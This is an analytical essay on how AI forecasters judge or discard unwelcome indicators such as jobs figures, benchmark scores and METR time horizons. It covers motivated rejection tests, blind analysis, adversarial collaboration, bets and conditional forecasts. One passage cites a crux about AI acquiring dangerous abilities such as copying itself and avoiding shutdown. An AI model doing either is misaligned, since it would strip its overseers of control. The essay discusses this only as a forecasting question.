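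Respondents knew the tests were doubtful, but only 8% suggested the sketch was wrong. Three-quarters invented a connection, for example that Tom had struggled as a child and wanted to help others. In two further scenarios, one social and one physical, respondents doubted the original report more often. Across all three scenarios, they blamed the report in 37% of the answers and added a new assumption in about 52%.

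In a second experiment, with only 29 people, a credible report contradicted an earlier one that was anonymous or otherwise doubtful. Still, 38% of the answers added an assumption, while 35% rejected the first report. These results show how readily people invent a story to explain a contradiction, though the stories may be reasonable, since dull and orderly people do become teachers. Someone who sees benchmark scores rising fast while economic growth stays ordinary will probably think of slow adoption or uncounted free services well before checking whether either applies.

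### The jobs figures of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, leaving fewer than 20,000 new jobs in each month. Within hours President Donald Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", but offered no evidence of tampering.

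Many employers answer the jobs survey late, so the bureau publishes a first estimate for each month and revises it twice as more answers arrive. Response rates had been falling for years, and the revisions for May and June were more than twice the usual size. The president could reasonably have complained that first estimates had become unreliable. Instead, he alleged that officials had falsified the figures to hurt him, and the evidence for that is poor.

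Officials who wanted to embarrass the president would hardly have started by overstating job growth in May and June. The bureau also checked its survey against separate tax records, which cover nearly every employer. The preliminary comparison, published in September, suggested that the economy had about 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the survey had shown. The president's supporters had a point that this was a serious error, and most of it built up under his predecessor. But the error made hiring look too strong, so it doesn't support the claim that the July report made hiring look too weak.

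His earlier treatment of the same statistics counts against him too. In March 2017, when the jobs report for his first full month in office was good, his press secretary passed on his opinion of the figures: "They may have been phony in the past, but it's very real now." The accusation also suggested that the numbers should improve once McEntarfer had gone. The next report, under an acting commissioner, put August's job growth at 22,000 and turned June's small gain into a loss. (Someone who blamed the permanent staff would not have expected her departure to change anything.)

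### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask about anyone who rejects an indicator.

- Did people know about the flaw before the reading came out? Late replies to the jobs survey were an old problem, but nobody had reported rigging.
- Does independent evidence show the flaw? This means evidence other than the fact that the reading looks wrong, such as the tax records.
- Is the flaw large enough, and does it push the reading in the right direction? The people who blamed free digital services for the productivity slowdown after 2004 had a real flaw that was much too small.
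- Would the person have raised the flaw against a welcome reading? Past comments on the same indicator are the best guide.
- Does the repair predict something new? If rejecting the reading has no consequences that anyone could check, it has only removed an inconvenience.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed the idea behind the last question around 1970. He thought scientists could legitimately protect a theory's central claims by changing the assumptions around them. Such a change is progressive if it lets the theory predict a new fact, and more so if observers then confirm that fact. It is ad hoc if it adds no new predictions, or if none of its new predictions come true. By this standard, proposing that Neptune existed was progressive, while proposing Vulcan led to a new prediction that failed.

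Lakatos gave no time limit, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a scientist could therefore defend a failing theory indefinitely by saying its success was still to come. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by attaching a date to the prediction.

Whether to reject an indicator depends mainly on independent evidence of the flaw and on the flaw's size and direction. A person with a strong motive can still be right, and someone may discover a real flaw only after the reading comes out, as the OPERA team did when it found a loose cable after reporting faster-than-light neutrinos. We can judge how far to trust a person's choice of which flaws to mention by looking at how they treated the indicator before and how they treat readings they welcome.

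Checking only the unwelcome readings skews the evidence even when every rejection is justified. Suppose a forecaster has 100 readings that favour their belief and 100 that count against it, and 20 in each group have a serious flaw. They check only the unfavourable ones and correctly throw out 20. That leaves 100 favourable readings and 80 unfavourable ones, so about 56% of the remaining evidence supports the belief, although the full set was evenly split.

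### "The world growing at 10%"

In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as able as people at most tasks) were "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". He added, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He wanted to see economic growth to match if AI was another industrial revolution. Sceptics use the same argument to dismiss rising benchmark scores altogether.

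By then, researchers had complained for years that test questions leak into training data and that developers train models to do well on popular tests.

Independent evidence supports discounting benchmark scores but contradicts the idea that the gains are an illusion. Naam's comparison with research tasks inside AI companies suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. But AI's success rate on the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index has also risen steeply, and developers could not have achieved that by memorising answers to old tests.

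Hacking inflates benchmark scores, as the objection requires, but ordinary growth is weak evidence of how much. Suppose no scores were inflated by hacking, and AI could halve the time needed for a third of all work. The same workers could then produce 1 ÷ (1 − 1/6), or 1.2, times as much. If firms took ten years to reach that level, AI would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. The world economy would then grow about 5% a year, half of Nadella's figure.

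It is unclear whether Nadella would have raised the same objection to a score he welcomed. Two months earlier, Microsoft had promoted its own small model, Phi-4, partly on its results in mathematics competitions. But he was objecting to companies using scores to declare a milestone, which is compatible with using scores to compare models. Microsoft also had a financial interest, because under its contract at the time it stood to lose access to OpenAI's later technology once OpenAI declared that it had reached general intelligence. That interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the scores are inflated.

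If benchmark hacking explains the gains, they should shrink on tests that developers have not seen. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more specific explanation in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He noted that AI had beaten people at many exams without much effect on GDP, and he blamed tests in which an AI system gets its instructions once, works without human help, and starts each task with no memory of the last. If he is right, scores should be lower on tests that involve interaction with people and memory across tasks, and those scores should predict usefulness better.

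METR found in November 2026 that AI does worse on tasks needing judgement, which is loosely consistent with Yao's repair. But the finding fits equally well with the rival explanation that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so it only partly supports the repair. Nadella's argument is a good reason to ignore a company's announcement about its own progress, but not to conclude that little progress has happened.

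### "The schlep will take longer"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "we're literally running out of benchmarks" because models improve so fast. He attributed their modest usefulness to missing abilities, such as using a computer or remembering earlier work, which he expected developers to add soon. He thought it plausible that "the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling". Fitting existing models into firms is tedious, and before firms finish that work, developers may build AI that doesn't need it. The economic effect could then arrive suddenly, so ordinary growth beforehand would not support scepticism.

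The weakness he saw in the growth figures was an old one, which Paul David had described for electric motors and Kokotajlo for AI.

The survey of executives that Gao describes is good independent evidence that firms use AI lightly.

Such light use is enough to explain ordinary growth. If every worker used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, the average among executives who used it, and worked twice as fast during that time, output would rise by 1.5 ÷ 40, or 3.75%. That is about 1.2 points a year over three years, and presumably less in reality because many workers don't use AI at all. Delayed adoption explains less in software, where use is already heavy. Demirer and his co-authors found that software releases rose far less than coding activity. If other industries follow the same path, deeper use will bring smaller gains than Aschenbrenner expects.

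It is hard to judge whether Aschenbrenner applies the same standard to figures that support his forecast. Elsewhere in the essay he counts the rapid growth of OpenAI's revenue as a sign of AI's rising value. Slow adoption should distort revenue too if it hides AI's value from economic figures, but revenue measures what early customers pay, so it can respond long before output across the economy does. He therefore isn't necessarily inconsistent in relying on one while discounting the other. He later started an investment fund that bets on his forecast, which gives him a stake, as the OpenAI contract gave Nadella one.

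The repair does lead to a new prediction. Aschenbrenner expected AI that works like a colleague by 2027, and a jump in economic value could follow once firms can adopt it with little reorganisation. Someone who expects adoption to take decades predicts no jump. We can't tell from present figures which view is right, because today's agents finish long software tasks but still do badly on much other work, and each side can reasonably say that the decisive product has not arrived. For the prediction to be a fair test, its supporters would have to say what such a product must be able to do, and say it before they see the growth figures that follow. Aschenbrenner also called the jump only plausible, so its absence would count only slightly against his view.

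Even if his argument passes every test, it shows only that ordinary growth is weak evidence about AI's abilities. A forecaster who accepts it should return to the probability they held before looking at growth. Any further confidence that transformative AI is close must come from the benchmarks, to which the five questions also apply.

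## Which procedures stop forecasters from discarding inconvenient indicators?

Several procedures make it obvious when a forecaster has discarded an unwelcome reading, though none can prevent it. The five tests for a motivated rejection work better with a record made before the reading arrived, because people misremember what they expected. Writing down the expected reading is the easiest way to make that record, and AI forecasters have done it often enough to reveal its faults. Hiding the answer until analysts have settled their method is stricter, but this is seldom possible when someone else publishes the indicator.

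### Stating the expected reading first

Forecasters write down the rival hypotheses, the indicator reading each one predicts, the date they will check it, and how far each reading would move the forecast. When the date comes, they either make the promised change or explain publicly why they haven't.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did most of this in 2025. At the start of the year he thought there was a decent case for very fast progress, and he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August he wrote that very fast progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, 2025). METR's figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes (tdko, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025). Greenblatt lowered his chance of full automation by the start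 of 2029 to about 15%, and his chance of it by 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% multiplies the odds by 0.53, so by Bayes's theorem he treated the reading as about half as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't. That seems a sensible weight for one disappointing result. He also noted that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically, and counted this in favour of continued fast progress.

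He then made new predictions that could fail. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. He gave only about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, because that would take a doubling every 96 days.

The horizon soon grew faster than Greenblatt expected. METR's revised set of tasks put GPT-5 at about 3.5 hours, and doubling every 170 days would have taken the best system to about 7.4 hours six months later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt explained that when models first beat his expectations, he treated the results as mostly ordinary variation. When the next models beat them again, he revised his forecast in the opposite direction from before. It is hard to accuse him of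 picking his evidence, since he revised in both directions on the same indicator within a year.

However, he described the 8 hours as what fast progress "might have looked like" without giving it a probability, so readers can't check whether he was right to settle on 15%.

Forecasters also need to write down their linking assumption, which is what they think benchmark scores imply about when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect transformative AI to come late because they think benchmarks reveal little, not because they expect low scores. It gives this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the start-up Mechanize. Two forecasters who disagree in this way could both correctly predict the same score and learn nothing about whose timeline is right.

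A distant prediction is much more useful if it comes with nearer ones. In another post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had also said what people should see before then. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) goes further by naming the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts on Aschenbrenner's essay. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

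A threshold fixed in advance still leaves room for argument if deciding whether it has been crossed takes discretion. Anthropic set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research and kept the right to interpret it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

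### Grading a whole scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop, based on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the forecasters' method, which is to write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

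Measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario put the takeoff in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual results varied a good deal.

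| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% at the start |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June | Reached by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |

The forecasters got 65% by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category was reasonable, and the forecasters published both results, but they chose it after seeing the numbers. It would have been better to fix the weights in April 2025.

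Because of a mistake, the line in the project's original graph rose faster than a central line from its model. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published line, but at 1.04 times the pace of the model's. Readers had only the published graph. In August 2025, tdko noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the graph showed 4 hours by the end of the year, and took this as strong evidence against the forecast. This was a fair test of the published prediction, though the model had done well.

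Grades also depend on the starting value. The project's grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low. In a discussion on the website Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the level in early 2025, not about the rate of growth.

The forecasters graded themselves, which helped them catch the faulty graph but also left them to interpret vague predictions. One reader pointed out that they had graded the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company. A single pace figure also assumes that events are following the same story at a different speed. If AI progress were going to level off in 2028, a pace of 65% would still produce a date for the takeoff. The method covers this only in its third step, where the forecasters judge whether events have departed from the story altogether.

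### When a reading defeats the forecaster's own model

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) had to account for METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expected that during 2027 a leading company would start to prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

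When a model gives a reported result a 4% probability, either the model or the report may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high half the time if the true speedup were at least 1.7, and one time in ten if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model should then put the chance of such a speedup at 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.096), or about 17%. The forecasters instead kept only the model runs that matched METR's figure, which makes sense if they had little trust in the model's odds. They may have been right to distrust the model, since progress had already beaten their expectations in the spring. But they had not said beforehand how much they trusted it, so readers can't tell whether they would have been as quick to set its odds aside after a disappointing result.

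They also tried to explain the miss but could not reach strong conclusions. When they required the model to match a speedup of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the predicted date moved later.

The public evidence for this change of forecast is thin. Lifland and colleagues said METR's report influenced them most, and warned that their staff-survey method might be too optimistic because it relies on self-reports. They posted quickly and asked readers to point out mistakes, but readers cannot check METR's report because Anthropic heavily redacted it. METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it.

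### Hiding the answer

In a blind analysis, researchers choose their method, look for faults and decide which data to exclude before they can see the result. They then reveal the result and publish it, whatever it is. This removes the temptation to stop looking for errors once the result looks right, a habit that probably helped keep measurements of the speed of light too low for years.

Physicists guard against discarding inconvenient results by hiding key information from the people doing the analysis. In the early 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which he calculated using an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to set the angle near 340 degrees without telling him the exact value, and measured it only when he had finished everything else. For the muon experiment at Fermilab, two people outside the team set the main clock to a secret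 speed and kept the number in sealed envelopes until 2021. In 2010 a few members of LIGO, which looks for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues analysed it and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake.

The evidence for blinding is better in medicine, where it usually means hiding which treatment a patient received. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same kind of outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds by 36% on average. The outcomes were subjective, so the finding applies best to indicators that need judgement, such as whether an AI system's report is as good as a professional's.

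Researchers who test AI could blind the decision about whether a suspicious success counts as cheating. Suppose a new system succeeds in 20 of 40 attempts at hour-long tasks, but four of the successes look like cheating. Counting those four as failures would lower the success rate from 50% to 40%. For a system like the invented one with a 64-minute horizon, the same fall in the odds at every task length would cut the horizon to about 40 minutes. Analysts who know that 64 minutes fits the trend may be more inclined to count the four attempts as successes. A colleague could remove the system's name and the scores from the records before anyone judges them, though people who know the systems well might recognise the writing style.

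Forecasters who only read the results can try a weaker version, in which they read how researchers built an indicator and record how much they trust it before looking at the numbers. Kinniment and colleagues made this possible by describing their methods before their results. But their title includes the claim that capabilities "are improving rapidly", so a colleague would have to pass on the methods without the title.

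Blinding protects against wishful analysis but not against faulty instruments. The OPERA team analysed its data blind, using deliberately outdated timing corrections until it had settled its method. It still measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, because a loose cable had distorted the timing.

### Working with people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree on the evidence that would change their minds and then look for it together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes 22 participants, half of them worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 and half sceptical. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours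 on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4's release, not to the sceptics' arguments. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

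The researchers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a participant's forecast, and measured how useful each one was. In their example, a worried participant with a 25% forecast considers a question that has a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower the forecast to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the two new forecasts must average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), so the question is useful because they are far apart.

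One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would take such a finding seriously because they wanted demonstrations more than theory, and the worried participants would become somewhat less worried if there was none by then. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%.

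Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were poor cruxes, so an unusually good or bad year for growth would have done little to settle this dispute. This may not hold for disputes about takeoff, where the two sides often predict different growth. One of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Participants might be deferring to their peers, but the researchers think it more likely that they would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information.

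The study was better at finding the source of the disagreement than at reducing it. For example, both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant work by 2100, but the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The study had few participants, some of them recruited through its funder and people close to the funder, so the figures describe these two groups and not expert opinion in general.

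### Bets and conditional forecasts

A bet requires two people to agree on a date and a test, and makes it expensive to reinterpret the result. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined this as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* could therefore mark the claim false without a dispute over what "general intelligence" means. It also marks as false a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a million-dollar mathematics problem in 2025. One such miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions fail two times in five.

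Betting money is a poor test of beliefs about catastrophe or limitless wealth, because the winnings would then be worthless or unnecessary. One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would owe $129 in 2030, also adjusted for inflation. The bet would then have a positive expected value for him if he thinks the chance of survival is below 129 ÷ 200, or about 65%. If he could borrow only at 5.5% above inflation, he would gain from the bet at almost any level of pessimism, so observers can infer his view of AI from it only if they know his borrowing rate.

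A conditional forecast needs no money. The forecaster gives one probability for an outcome if some event happens and another if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because policymakers can see how a decision would change the outlook. For judging indicators, the main benefit is that the forecaster commits in advance to how they will respond to the evidence.

People can break that commitment by changing the condition. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's data showed horizons doubling faster. Another reason was that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, lowering the requirement this much brings the date forward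 by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift in his median. He disclosed this, and the new requirement may be better. But the new forecast rests partly on a new assumption linking horizons to automated coding, and METR's data could not show whether the old one was wrong.

Scoring many forecasts shows errors that single bets can't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A good record at predicting world events evidently didn't guarantee accuracy on AI. Todd also included his own March 2025 article and found its forecasts too slow.

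### Running the old indicator beside the new one

Replacing an indicator is often justified, but it also gives a forecaster a chance to drop bad news. To prevent this, researchers can run the old and new indicators on the same things for a while, publish the difference, and only then switch. Teams that measure sea level from space do this. Before the Sentinel-6 satellite took over from Jason-3, the two flew about 30 seconds apart for a year, so they measured nearly the same water and any offset was easy to see.

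METR did much the same when it changed its tasks and testing software. No single conversion factor would have worked, because o3's horizon fell while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose. Joining the old series to the new one at o3 would have given a different trend from joining them at Sonnet 4.5. Joining two series by their overlap works best when the difference between them is constant, and for a test it is better to recalculate the old systems' scores where possible.

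The new test also has to start while the old one still separates systems. Once every strong system scores near 100% on the old test, the overlap can no longer show how the two scales compare. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

The AI Futures Project has added indicators without dropping its old one, time horizons. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed the weaknesses of time horizons and introduced two more ways to forecast automated coding, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus one. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast and the gain doubles every six months, they will work 2, 3 and 5 times as fast after six, twelve and eighteen months. The forecast hardly changed, so it is unlikely that Lifland and colleagues added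 the methods to escape an unwelcome result.

### A filled-in example

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about the chance of a software-driven explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly without needing more chips. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Some of their predictions wouldn't help show who is right. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year, presumably wouldn't be surprised by either.

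OpenAI's internal time horizon on research tasks might separate them better. Naam's figures put it at about 12 minutes at 80% reliability in autumn 2026. If it doubled every 131 days, the recent pace on METR's tasks, it would reach roughly 2 hours by December 2027. To reach 8 hours by then, it would have to double about every two and a half months.

The record should list the indicator's flaws before anyone knows the reading, with the direction of each.

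- Staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make the figure too low.
- OpenAI could change how it counts tasks. Both sides should accept a new version only if OpenAI also publishes the old one for the same months.
- An explosion could begin at another company. Naam could use little data from Anthropic, because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Suppose both men agree that the figure has an 80% chance of being sound. If it is sound and an explosion is coming within three years, there is a 15% chance of a reading under 2 hours, a 25% chance of one from 2 to 8 hours, and a 60% chance of one over 8 hours. If it is sound and no explosion is coming, those chances are 70%, 25% and 5%. If it is unsound, they are 50%, 30% and 20% whether or not an explosion is coming. These numbers are invented, and neither man has endorsed them. The table below weights the sound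 and unsound cases by 0.8 and 0.2, with Kokotajlo starting at 55% and Erdil at 15%.

| Reading in December 2027 | Chance if an explosion is coming | Chance if not | Kokotajlo moves to | Erdil moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 22% | 66% | 29% | 6% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 26% | 26% | 55% | 15% |
| Over 8 hours | 52% | 8% | 89% | 53% |

Kokotajlo should think an explosion unlikely if the reading is under 2 hours, and Erdil should think one slightly more likely than not if it is over 8 hours. On average, the reading would close 20% to 25% of the gap between their forecasts. That is far more than the 5% for the Forecasting Research Institute's crux, so these invented probabilities probably overstate how informative the indicator is.

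The 80% chance that the figure is sound has to apply whether the reading is high or low. If Kokotajlo saw a low reading and then cut that chance to 30%, his probability would fall to 46% instead of 29%. But at 30%, a reading over 8 hours would have raised it only to 72% instead of 89%. Similarly, if Erdil cut his trust to 30% after a high reading, his probability would be 27% instead of 53%, but he would then have to give up most of what he could have learned from a low reading.

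They should also agree now on what to do if OpenAI stops publishing the figure. The simplest rule is that both keep their original forecasts, unless they wrote down beforehand why a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be more likely to stop publishing it.
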